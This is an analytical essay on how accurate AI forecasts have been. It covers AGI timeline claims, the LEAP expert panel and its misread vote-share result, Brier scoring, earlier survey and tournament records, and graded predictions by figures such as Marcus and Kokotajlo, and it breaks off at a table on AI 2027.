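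That same month, Altman predicted that AGI would arrive at the end of 2026, according to the Chinese technology press article *奥特曼最后一战！4个月后，交付AGI* (新智元, 2026). The article suggests a commercial motive, since OpenAI plans to go public in 2027 and has to impress investors before then. Days after Altman's prediction, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and said the model marked the beginning of the "AGI era", according to *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (International Business Times, 2026).

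On 6 December, Altman said that humanity was "on the eve of the singularity", the point at which AI advances too fast for people to understand or control. *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026) notes that this point has no agreed measurable threshold, so nobody can check the claim. Altman was more definite about policy. He is not very confident that full recursive self-improvement would go well for people, and wants limits on how fast and how far it goes. The heads of both companies therefore treat AI-driven research as close enough to need rules, although both have a commercial interest in making their models sound powerful.

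### New methods

Some researchers think that language models, however large, lack something essential. In 2024, before reasoning models appeared, François Chollet said that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by five to ten years, because the whole industry had followed it into language models (quoted in Afifi-Sabet, 2026, *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*). LeCun, who favours systems that learn how the physical world behaves, said in January 2025 that the current kind of language model had perhaps three to five years left. Nearly two years later, language models are still at the centre of every leading AI system, but his forecast runs to 2030.

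Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI, told Patel in November 2025 that the field was moving from an age of scaling to an age of research. He argued that models still generalise much worse than people do, and that a hundred times more computation would not fix that. Hassabis expects to need both scaling and research, and said in August 2025 that AGI might come towards the early end of his five-to-ten-year range. Both spoke before the models of 2026 came out, so their views may have changed.

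Progress could be fast even if it depends on new methods. Reasoning models were a new method, and developers built them on existing language models within months. If AI takes over AI research, it could also find the methods that Sutskever and LeCun think are missing. Patel now believes roughly this. He agrees with the sceptics about what current models can't do, but expects later models to solve the problem.

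### Better use of existing models

On an earnings call in August, Huang predicted that Nvidia may soon need only about 40,000 human employees, working with 400,000 or even 4 million digital ones. He also said that AGI had already arrived for many tasks. His main evidence was a result on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which an agent must work out the rules and goal of an unfamiliar game by looking at a 64-by-64 grid and pressing a few keys.

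Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16%, according to 新智元. Nvidia then put the same model in a scaffold called AVO, and it scored 100%. The scaffold keeps a memory that survives when the model's working text fills up, so the agent doesn't repeat mistakes. A supervisor program monitors the agent and steers it to another strategy when it keeps repeating itself without progress.

Chollet objected within hours that Nvidia had earned its perfect score on the public demonstration games, which is not the same as a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3. Developers can adjust a scaffold until it handles games they have already seen, so it needs to be tested on hidden ones. Even so, a rise of 70 points without any change to the model suggests that a good scaffold can matter a great deal on long tasks. The result is much weaker support for Huang's prediction of millions of digital workers, who would have to handle unclear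 instructions and know the company they work for. Huang also has a stake in the prediction, because every digital worker would need Nvidia's chips.

Like Huang, Narayanan expects AI's value to come from its application, but they disagree about how fast firms can get it. Narayanan expects the effects to take decades.

### Who is on the LEAP panel?

Well-known people with strong opinions are a poor sample of what experts think. LEAP, which runs from June 2025 to 2028, asks a larger group the same questions and has them explain their answers. Its experts include 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. The panel also has 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public.

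In the first three rounds, experts from different professions gave much the same answers. The organisers compared pairs of professions on each suitable question and found a statistically significant difference in 32 of 408 comparisons, when chance alone would produce about 20. Economists were therefore not noticeably more sceptical than computer scientists. Individuals disagreed widely, however. The most optimistic quarter of experts predicted that drugs discovered by AI would account for at least 50% of the sales of newly approved American drugs in 2040, while the least optimistic quarter predicted 10% or less.

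The public expected less progress than experts on 71% of the questions and more on 21%. For example, the median expert thought generative AI would assist with 18% of American working hours in 2030, while the public's median was 10%.

### A vote share misread as a probability

LEAP's first report initially gave a misleading answer to the question most relevant to the speed of progress. The report described three scenarios for 2030. In the "rapid" one, AI does years of research in days or weeks, outperforms any software engineer and develops new cures for cancer by itself. In the "slow" one, AI is a useful assistant but does not transform society. According to the report, experts gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance and the slow one 28%.

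But the question asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would, in December 2030, choose each scenario as the closest match to reality. The same answer can come from very different beliefs about the future. One expert who answers 23% for "rapid" might be certain that 23% of the panel will choose it and most of the others will choose "moderate", so that "rapid" has almost no chance of winning the vote. Another might see a 23% chance that progress is so fast that everyone chooses "rapid", and a 77% chance that nobody does, which also gives an expected share of 23%.

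A panellist can also choose the rapid scenario without believing that every part of it has come true, if they think it fits better than the other two. The organisers corrected the report after readers pointed out these problems in November 2025. It now says that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario, so quoting a "23% chance of rapid progress" from LEAP repeats the mistake.

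### Why the panel's median for AGI is 2050

In wave 8 (20 April to 11 May 2026), LEAP asked for the probability that more than half of its panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave 80%. If it happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The median superforecaster expects it in 2047.

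The overall chance of AGI by 2050 is about 40% (half of 80%), and it reaches 50% only in the late 2050s. Multiplying medians from two questions is rough, but it shows that the panel's typical view is more cautious than the 2050 date suggests when people quote it without the condition, as they often do.

The Forecasting Research Institute also used a demanding definition of AGI. In every mainly non-physical occupation, a commercially available system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. It may cost no more than five times as much as human labour. If a claims handler costs €40 an hour, an AI that costs €200 for the same work would still meet the cost limit. But a system that beat excellent handlers, lawyers and programmers would fail if it could do only 85% of a therapist's tasks well enough.

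On other questions, the public expected slower progress, a smaller impact and less benefit than either experts or superforecasters did:

| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year AI completes eight-hour software tasks with 80% success (median) | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| Expected impact by 2040, asked in summer 2025 (scale up to 10) | 7.86 | 7.50 | 7.18 |
| The same, asked in spring 2026 | 8.06 | 7.89 | 7.25 |
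| Share expecting a positive effect on the US over 20 years | 57.5% | 69.8% | 42.0% |

The impact scale compares AI with earlier technologies. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards; level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity; and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Experts give level 8 a 35% chance and levels 9 and 10 a combined 35%, so they think AI is about as likely to surpass electricity as to equal it. Superforecasters raised their estimates the most over the nine months.

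### Wave 4 on AI research

Wave 4, in November and December 2025, covered AI's effect on AI research and on technology companies. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, five years ahead of the median forecast, though the test had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five of them, and earlier models had solved three between them.

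In their other answers, the experts expected the industry to grow steadily. The median expert expected the world's hyperscale data centres, those of at least 100 megawatts, to reach a capacity of 92 gigawatts by the end of 2030, up from 36 in 2024. Experts expected people with up to a year's experience to make up about 7% of new hires at the largest technology companies through 2040, compared with 15% in 2019 and 2023. Some blamed AI for the lower share, and others blamed the economy.

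The median expert also expected leading AI companies to be worth $20 million per employee by the end of 2030, up from $14.2 million in 2025, or growth of about 7% a year. The rise would probably be much steeper if AI were about to replace most of these companies' researchers. The typical expert in late 2025 evidently did not expect AI-driven research to transform AI companies within five years.

### How far apart are the panel and the company leaders?

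Definitions explain part of the gap between LEAP's 2050 and executives' dates. Huang's AGI has to handle only "many tasks", and GPT-6 Astra falls far short of LEAP's standard, so either could count as AGI under a looser definition without contradicting the panel. But definitions can't explain the gap with Patel or Kokotajlo. AI as good as the best expert in every field would pass LEAP's test if it were cheap enough, and both men expect it about twenty years earlier than the median expert does.

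The same gap appears in forecasts for jobs. In May 2025 Amodei said that AI could raise unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. LEAP's median expert that year expected white-collar employment to keep growing, but with AI slowing the rise to 2% by 2030, compared with 6.8% on the earlier trend.

The panel gave its AGI dates before most of the events that changed Patel's mind. Wave 8 closed on 11 May, before the speed-up that Amodei dates to the summer, the Millennium Prize solution in October and METR's assessment of Anthropic in November. Panellists who give these events weight will probably choose earlier dates when LEAP next asks about AGI, though those who expect scarce chips or unfamiliar occupations to hold AI back have less reason to change theirs.

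## How accurate have surveys and tournaments been?

The typical LEAP expert expects AGI about twenty years later than Patel or Kokotajlo does, and nobody can check either date yet. But researchers have been collecting AI forecasts since 2016, and the dates for many of those have now passed.

### How to score a forecast

For yes-or-no questions, the usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between forecast and outcome. A perfect score is zero, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. In 2022, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, and a group of experts gave 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025, so the superforecasters scored (1 − 0.023)², or 0.95, and the experts scored (1 − 0.086)², or 0.84. If it hadn't, they would have scored 0.0005 and 0.007.

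A forecaster can't improve this score by exaggerating. Someone who believes that an event has probability q but reports p should expect an average error of

(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

which is smallest when p equals q. If q is 30%, an honest answer has an expected error of 0.21, and a confident "no" has one of 0.30. A single question proves little, though, because things with a 2.3% chance do sometimes happen. A fair comparison needs many questions, including some about events that never came.

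For other questions, forecasters predict a number, such as the best score on a test at the end of the year. They give a median, the value that the result is equally likely to fall above or below, and often a range that should contain the result nine times out of ten. For example, two people might both forecast a median of 40%, one with a range of 35% to 45% and the other with 15% to 85%. If the result is 62%, both medians are 22 points too low, but only the first person was overconfident, because the second person's range contains the result. Medians that are too low on most questions suggest a bias, and ranges that miss much more often than one time in ten suggest overconfidence.

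Carlini (2025), a computer scientist, found overconfidence in forecasts before the results were known. He asked visitors to his website 30 questions about AI in 2027 and 2030, and requested ranges that they were 90% sure would contain the answer. One question asked what share of competitors the best AI would beat in a programming contest. Respondents could have answered "0% to 100%", but their ranges were so narrow and scattered that no possible result lies inside more than half of them. A few people put the top of their range below 50%, although OpenAI's o1 had probably passed that mark already. Carlini saw the same pattern on every question, both among people who expect AGI soon and among people who think language models will never be useful.

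### The 2022 tournament

The Olympiad forecasts come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and experts answered 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 questions with known answers. Four of them were about AI tests, and AI did better on each test than most participants had thought likely.

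| Result that AI reached | Probability from experts | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

If we treat each row as a yes-or-no question, the experts' average Brier score is 0.58 and the superforecasters' is 0.82. Both groups would have scored better by answering 50% every time. The first three tests are now too easy to separate the leading models.

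Over all 38 questions, however, the experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate, and the experts did worse on climate technology. Capturing carbon dioxide directly from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, against forecasts of $4.50 from the superforecasters and $3.50 from the experts. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, so they may simply have been more optimistic about technology, which made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate.

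Most individual participants also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumes no change and one that extends the current trend. The rules had an advantage because many questions were about unlikely events or slow-moving quantities. The median forecast of all participants was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but no more accurate than extending the trend.

In this tournament, participants' accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with how likely they thought various catastrophes were by 2100. This matters because people often use a forecaster's short-term record to decide how far to trust their long-term views. One question due in 2030 is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and experts 9%.

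### What AI researchers expected

In 2016 Katja Grace, who studies forecasts of AI, asked leading AI scientists when machines would reach 32 milestones, from folding laundry to proving publishable theorems, and 352 of them answered. The blogger Alexander graded their answers in 2023 in *Through a Glass Darkly*. The experts had been too optimistic about six milestones and too pessimistic about six others. The only result outside their 90% ranges was AI's continued failure to beat the best human players of the video game Angry Birds. The experts had expected AI to write a good high school history essay in 2023, the year Alexander judged that it did.

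Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022, with the same wording and mostly new respondents. This time nine milestones came earlier than the median forecast, eight of them early enough to fall outside the 90% ranges, and none came later. ChatGPT came out three months after the survey and reached five milestones that the experts had expected to take between four and ten years. Respondents also gave future dates for things AI had already done. The typical respondent expected AI to beat champion poker players in 2027, but the AI Pluribus had done so in 2019.

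Alexander suspects that many respondents pick a reasonable-sounding number of years, such as six for a problem that seems hard but not impossible, regardless of the current date. Between 2016 and 2022, the predicted date for the typical milestone moved three years later. It would have moved six years if respondents had thought only in years from the present, and not at all if they had stuck to calendar dates. Answers also depended heavily on a question's wording. In 2016, respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2061, but when Grace asked about automating every occupation, the median was 2138.

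The largest forecasting errors were in mathematics. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023, who gave several milestones at least a 50% chance of being reached by 2028. According to VentureBeat, the respondents expected all but four of 39 tasks to become feasible within ten years. Two of the exceptions were proving publishable theorems, which they expected to take 22 years, and solving a long-standing open problem such as a Millennium Prize problem, which they expected to take 27. Another survey, of more than 1,000 researchers, followed in December 2024.

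| Survey | Publishable theorems | A problem of Millennium Prize difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2066 | – |
| 2022 | 2037 | – |
| 2023 | 2045 | 2050 |
| 2024 | – | about 2054 |
| AI reached it | 2026 at the latest | 2026 |

The forecast date for AI solving a Millennium-type problem moved four years later between the last two surveys, while AI was rapidly getting better at mathematics. The 2016 respondents also look less accurate now than they did in 2023, because their forecast for theorems was off by about forty years.

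Researchers misjudged the order of events as well as the speed. In the 2022 survey, the order in which experts expected AI to reach milestones had a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 with the actual order. In 2023, they expected a machine to be able to wire a new house five years before one could prove publishable theorems, but AI now proves such theorems and still does not wire houses.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that optimists may be more likely to answer such surveys. If so, the typical AI researcher's expectations about mathematics were even less accurate than the respondents'. LEAP's experts did better. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. That is an easier target than solving one alone,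 but the forecast still put the likely date well over a decade earlier than the 2024 survey did.

### Forecasts for 2025

At the end of 2024, when many people thought AI progress was stalling, the website AI Digest asked its readers what would happen in 2025. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports that 421 people answered between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. OpenAI announced o3 during those weeks, so some respondents knew that the best score on FrontierMath, a test of extremely hard mathematics problems, had risen from 2% to 24%.

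Epoch AI later compared the answers with the results:

| Benchmark | Best score at first | After o3 | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 2% | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine learning problems; human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | – | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | – | 62% | 82% |
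| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |

Three of the five medians were within eight points of the result, or the equivalent on RE-Bench. That is much better than the 2022 tournament's record, partly because the respondents had to look only a year ahead. They also expected unusually fast AI progress, with half predicting that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Respondents came mainly through AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X, and most of those who had worked in AI had done so for five years or less.

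Forecasts for Cybench seem to have been far off for two reasons. Some respondents thought the test was hard and didn't extrapolate from past scores. Others expected AI companies to keep quiet about high scores, which might suggest that their models could carry out cyberattacks. Forecasts for SWE-Bench Verified were too high. Respondents reasoned that developers were training hard for that test and that scores rise quickly once they pass the halfway point. Both arguments seem sound, and Epoch AI could not say for certain why scores stopped rising near 81%. Models had collectively solved 87% of the problems.

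Good medians can also hide careless answers. The highest possible average on RE-Bench is about 1.82, yet some people forecast more than that.

Respondents who expected such machines by 2030 forecast higher benchmark scores than the others but were no more accurate. Those who expected them later did slightly better, though the difference could easily be chance. So a year of benchmark results could not settle which group was right about the longer term, just as the 2022 tournament could not settle who was right about catastrophes.

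### LEAP's forecast of time horizons

Before LEAP's eighth wave closed, AI had nearly reached the level that experts in the survey forecast for the end of 2026 on one measure. The Forecasting Research Institute had asked how long METR's 80% time horizon would be by then. When the survey opened on 20 April, the record was 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among members of the public. On 8 May, three days before the deadline, METR published a horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview.

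The panel's answer is close to what the older trend implies. If the horizon doubled every 207 days, as it did from 2019 to early 2025, it would grow from 1.5 hours on 20 April to 3.5 hours by 31 December. Progress had recently been faster. In the eight and a half months before the survey, the record 80% horizon grew 3.6-fold, from GPT-5's 25 minutes in August 2025 (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*) to 1.5 hours. The same growth over the remaining eight and a half months of 2026 would have given 5.4 hours.

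The latest measurements exceed the panel's forecasts by even more. In the November update by Kinniment and colleagues, the best models finish tasks that take a person about a work week, according to Faisal. If that means a 50% horizon of 40 hours, and the 80% horizon is still four to six times shorter, the 80% horizon is now roughly 7 to 10 hours, or two to three times the panel's medians. Naam's conversion from Epoch's index gives a higher figure, 26.7 hours for 1 September, but he doesn't believe it describes real work. He says it is 133 times the horizon OpenAI found for its own internal work, which would therefore be about 12 minutes. The panellists underestimated results on METR's benchmark, but their forecast was still too high as a guide to everyday office work.

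### Which groups came closest?

The most recent comparison of different groups' forecasts is Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), which covers the 18 months to October 2026. Todd writes about AI and also answers LEAP's questions. By his account, superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and for the most part only the leaders of AI companies were too optimistic.

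FrontierMath is Todd's clearest example. Most LEAP panellists expected the best score to be below 32% at the end of 2026. It was about 40% at the end of 2025 and reached 94% in September. That error is too large for any plausible dispute about methods to explain away. Todd thinks one cause was that nobody knew in early 2025 whether the faster progress since 2024 would last. He often set his own forecasts about halfway between the fast trend and the slow one, and the fast one continued.

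Todd is generous in calling the company leaders only a little too optimistic. He suggests that what they promised within six months usually took between six and 18. The upper end is three times as long as promised, which would be a significant delay for a customer who had planned a product around it.

The date of the comparison also favours the optimists. A forecast for the end of 2026 can prove too low by September, if the result has already passed it, but it can't prove too high until the year is over. Similarly, if someone expects a breakthrough in 2040 and it comes in 2026, the error counts at once, but if someone expects it in 2030 and it never comes, the error won't count for years. An early tally therefore contains too many underestimates of progress. This can't explain errors as large as the one on FrontierMath, but the small misses deserve less weight until all the results are in.

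Superforecasters may also have learned from their mistakes. In 2022 they gave AI's eventual test results less than half the probability that experts did. In spring 2026 their forecast for the end-of-year time horizon was slightly higher than the experts', and they expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks two years sooner. Their 2022 record is therefore no longer a reason to assume they will forecast the slowest progress in the next round.

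### Benchmarks, revenue and social effects

Forecasters used to underestimate progress on AI benchmarks and overestimate much else. In 2019 the funder Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI from the forecasting platform Metaculus, and 69 had clear answers by June 2023. Open Philanthropy (2023) found no overall bias because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. Metaculus's combined forecasts were too low for benchmarks and too high for computing power and the number of research papers. They were also slightly too high for economic indicators, such as the stock market value of technology companies, though that could be chance.

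Some of those questions had little to do with AI. The computing questions, for example, included a ranking of supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations. But the forecasts were also overconfident. When a forecast was too optimistic, the true value was more likely to fall below its 10th percentile than between its 10th and 50th. If the ranges had been well calibrated, the true value would have fallen between the 10th and 50th percentiles four times as often as below the 10th.

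By 2025, forecasters were underestimating revenue as well:

| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 (AI Digest) | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| The same for OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $90 billion | $100 billion by July |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 4% | 5.7% |
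| Share of Americans naming computers or technology as the country's biggest problem, end of 2025 (AI Digest) | 2% | about 0.6% |

An outdated starting point accounts for part of the error in the first row. AI Digest told respondents that the companies' annualised revenue was $4.7 billion, but that total used OpenAI's figure from August 2024. By the end of the year, OpenAI was at about $5.5 billion and Anthropic at $0.9 billion, or $6.4 billion together. A forecast of $16 billion implies 3.4-fold growth from $4.7 billion. The same growth from $6.4 billion gives almost $22 billion, which would remove about 40% of the error. Epoch AI's own correction is smaller. It triples $6.4 billion to get $19.2 billion, because many respondents wrote that they expected revenue to double or triple.

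The rest of the error came from revenue growth, which was 4.8-fold in a year. Some respondents may have confused annualised revenue, which is the latest month's revenue multiplied by 12, with the total for 2025. Epoch AI doubts that many did. Of the 33 people who explained their answer, nine clearly meant annualised revenue, two clearly meant the 2025 total, and the other 22 were vague.

Respondents overestimated some social effects and underestimated others. They expected worry about technology to rise about three times as high as it did, and some of those with the highest forecasts had predicted a sudden public reaction to lost jobs. But they were too relaxed about biological and chemical weapons. When AI Digest asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk rating in several areas, the median respondent gave 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for AI acting autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological,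 radiological and nuclear threats. All three counted as having happened under the survey's rules. The average Brier score for these forecasts is 0.26, about the same as for someone who answers 50% to all three. Many respondents reasonably argued that AI would struggle to invent a new kind of weapon. But AI could also reach the higher rating by giving useful help to people with only basic training, and they wrongly expected it to fail at that too.

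Most forecasters correctly expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now. That was an easy forecast, since both usually change slowly, and predicting "no change" also did well in the 2022 tournament. Forecasters could be right about the economy and still miss most of the growth in AI companies' sales, because those sales are still so small relative to US output.

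## How accurate have individual forecasters been?

Tournament forecasters all answer the same questions by the same date, whereas individuals choose their own questions, often leave out the probability, and usually grade themselves. Scoring individuals fairly requires checking their original wording, holding them to the deadlines they set, and applying the same standard to optimists and sceptics. A forecast that comes true a year late therefore counts as wrong, and one whose wording supports two verdicts counts as unclear.

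### The State of AI Report's grades

Since 2018, the investor Nathan Benaich has ended each annual *State of AI Report* with up to ten predictions for the next 12 months, which are graded in the next edition. As of the latest *State of AI Report* (2026), 69 predictions had been graded, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. That is a hit rate of 48%, or 57% counting partial hits as half.

Half points for partly correct predictions affect the score most in the latest batch. Of the ten predictions from 2025, two were hits, five were partial and three were misses, so the score is 20% without half points and 45% with them. One of the five partial predictions was about opposition to data centres in the United States. State of AI Report lists it as partial because the opposition became a campaign issue, but the prediction also required an effect on the 2026 election results. The report came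 out on 8 October, almost four weeks before the midterm elections in which voters rejected nearly every data centre on the ballot. Someone grading the prediction in December might score it higher, though a vote against a data centre doesn't show that the issue changed who won office.

Benaich's team defends its 48% success rate by arguing that most of its predictions are about unlikely events. That rate would be excellent if the typical prediction had a 25% chance of coming true, but poor if it had a 70% chance. The team does not attach probabilities to its predictions, so nobody can tell which is closer.

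Up to the 2024 edition, its ten predictions about companies, products and adoption scored 75%, counting half points, and its 16 about research scored 63%. These groups are so small that the difference could easily be chance. Many of the wrong predictions were too early. In 2018 the team predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chipmakers would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China. This had not happened by the 2019 deadline, but by 2022 chips were at the centre of American export controls.

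The last of the nine new predictions in State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) is "AGI 2027". Lee (2026) points out in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* that it has no definition, whereas LEAP's experts had a detailed one. OpenAI has already said that GPT-6 Astra began the "AGI era", so a lenient grader could count the prediction as correct today, while a strict one could still reject it in 2040. Another prediction on the list is that an agent that has worked for customers for a month will fail half as often on unfamiliar tasks, with no change to the underlying model. This is far easier to check, and if it came true, it would also be good evidence against Patel's view that models can't learn on the job.

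### What executives said about 2025

The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Four Predictions on How AI Will Transform Your World This Year* (2026) reviews three well-known forecasts for 2025. Elon Musk said chatbots would become smarter than humans, Altman expected autonomous AI to enter the workforce, and Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of software code by the end of the year. None of this had happened by mid-January 2026. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that checks prominent forecasts against dated evidence, also marks all three as missed.

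Musk's forecast is the simplest to score, since models in December 2026 still fail at work that ordinary employees do well. In March 2025, Amodei gave his forecast about AI-written code three to six months to come true, but he did not make clear whose code he meant. If he meant all code, he was far off. He was closer if he meant only code at AI companies, but the forecast still can't count as right on the evidence from Google DeepMind, where AI wrote most of the production code by October 2026, a year after his deadline.

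Altman's forecast is harder to grade because he hedged it. He wrote in January 2025 that the first agents "may" join the workforce that year and materially change what companies produce. Programmers did start handing work to agents. Claude Code was earning more than $500 million a year by September 2025, according to AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), but general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT agent struggled to find users. Most executives surveyed in early 2026 had seen no effect on productivity. It is therefore unclear whether the first half of the forecast came true, and the second half was wrong to the extent that a forecast hedged with "may" can be wrong.

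AI Forecast Ledger counts only one of its five settled forecasts as a hit, Yudkowsky's bet against Christiano that AI would win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The bet shows that Yudkowsky thought this more likely than Christiano did, but he may not have thought it would probably happen. The site also says it logs "the loudest public predictions about AI", which tend to be extreme. Its 20% hit rate is therefore a poor estimate of how often executives are right in general.

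The site marks Hinton's forecast about radiologists wrong because their number in the United States grew by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023. That growth shows that his advice to stop training them was wrong. But it is weak evidence of whether AI had become better than radiologists at reading scans, which was his forecast, because employers could have kept hiring them either way.

### Forecasts of a plateau

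Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of language models, made seven short predictions for 2024 and later gave himself seven out of seven, but his score is lower under the same rule.

| Prediction for 2024 | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 7 to 10 models at GPT-4's level | Wrong | Epoch AI lists about 20 with similar training computation |
| "No massive advance (no GPT-5, or disappointing GPT-5)" | Unclear | No GPT-5, but the first reasoning models |
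| Price wars | Right | Developers competed hard on price |
| Very little moat for anyone | Unclear | Rivals caught up, but the same companies stayed in front |
| No robust solution to hallucinations | Right | Models still made things up |
| Modest lasting corporate adoption | Unclear | Few US firms used AI in production, but many were trying it |
| Modest profits, split 7 to 10 ways | Wrong | Nvidia earned enormous profits while leading developers lost money |

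If each unclear case counts as half a point, the score is 3.5 out of seven. A strict grader could give as few as two points and a lenient one as many as five.

The second prediction is the most relevant to whether progress has plateaued, and Marcus has a fair complaint about critics who mark it wrong. He used GPT-5 as his test and was right about it when most people were not. In January 2024, a prediction market gave a 76% chance that GPT-5 would come out before 2025. But the phrase before the brackets was broader, and reasoning models, which arrived that same year, turned out to be a major advance. Marcus correctly forecast a delay in one product line, but readers could easily take this for a forecast about the whole field.

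Marcus called *AI 2027* "a work of fiction, not a work of science". That judgement doesn't include a date or a measurable outcome, so it can't count for or against his track record.

An investor at Sequoia Capital predicted that 2026 would be "a tale of two AIs", with data centres and AGI delayed while adoption kept rising. He was right about adoption, which rose among US firms. He was wrong about AGI, at least judging by forecasters' expectations, because in 2026 Patel and several others moved their AGI dates earlier.

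In Transformer's *Nine AI predictions for 2026* (2026), Shakeel Hashim predicted the opposite, that talk of an AI slowdown would be "firmly put to bed" by the end of the year. He was right about the progress, but the talk continued into November, when Stanford's AI100 panel still argued that scaling was running out.

Some sceptical forecasts are still unresolved. *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025), a blog post written in response to *AI 2027*, predicts that AI will still not be "meaningfully self-improving" at the end of 2027. METR's finding that AI already speeds up Anthropic's research counts against this. But the prediction sets no threshold for "meaningfully", so the author could reply that a doubling does not qualify, and the disagreement could continue into 2028.

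### Kokotajlo's 2021 essay

In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Kokotajlo published *What 2026 looks like*, a story about the next five years of AI. He wrote the most plausible version of 2022 he could, then the most plausible 2023 given that 2022, and so on. Such a story is very unlikely to be right throughout. If he had a 70% chance of getting each year broadly right, he would have had a 17% chance of getting all five right. He wrote that he expected the real world to diverge from his story quickly.

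The verdicts below draw partly on his own review of the essay with the editor Clara Collier (Collier 2026, *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*).

| Year in the story | What he predicted | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Revenue repays the cost of training within about a year | Right |
| 2024 | No substantially bigger models | Unclear: developers trained some, but focused more on efficiency |
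| 2024 | The chip shortage eases | Wrong: it got worse |
| 2024 | Growth in chatbot use slows and the hype fades | Wrong: OpenAI's revenue tripled |
| 2025 | Developers gain more from running models for longer than from making them bigger | Right |
| 2025 | AI plays the board game Diplomacy as well as experts | Wrong date: Meta's Cicero played well in 2022 |
| 2026 | AI assistants do serious, lucrative work | Right |
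| 2026 | AI companions play video games with their users | Wrong: too expensive for the revenue |
| 2026 | No visible effect on world economic growth | Right |
| 2026 | The internet splits into camps with their own AI censorship and propaganda | Wrong |

Four out of ten is a better score than it may look, because these claims were far bolder than those most forecasters made in 2021. The forecast on longer running is the most impressive. "Making models bigger is not what's cool anymore," he wrote of 2025. He described systems, which he called bureaucracies, in which models write notes to themselves, call other models and check each other's work. Developers now call the notes chains of thought and the rest scaffolds.

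But he was wrong about how agents would arrive. He expected developers to train language models on games such as Diplomacy, but they used problems in mathematics, coding and web research. He also expected AI propaganda to reshape politics. He now says he "basically missed this", though he is unsure how much influence bots have because the people who run them don't publish results.

The essay's reputation is better than its accuracy warrants. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander, who later wrote *AI 2027* with Kokotajlo, said of him that "He got it all right". Alexander then listed several things Kokotajlo got wrong, but people remember the praise more easily than the list.

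People also remember the essay because it did well. If a hundred people had each written a five-year story with a 5% chance of looking prophetic, about five would look prophetic now, and nobody would discuss the other 95. Kokotajlo anticipated this objection in 2021 and challenged critics to produce an equally detailed story from that year. Few people had tried to write one, so luck is a less convincing explanation than it would be for a stock picker who beat thousands of rivals.

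### How is AI 2027 doing?

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) uses the same method for a story that runs from mid-2025 to superintelligence, with coding and then AI research fully automated in 2027. In a note added in November 2025, the authors explain that 2027 was their single most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. They therefore did not say that AGI would probably arrive in 2027, and it would be a mistake to grade them on that claim on 1 January 2028.

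| Measure | *AI 2027* | What happened |
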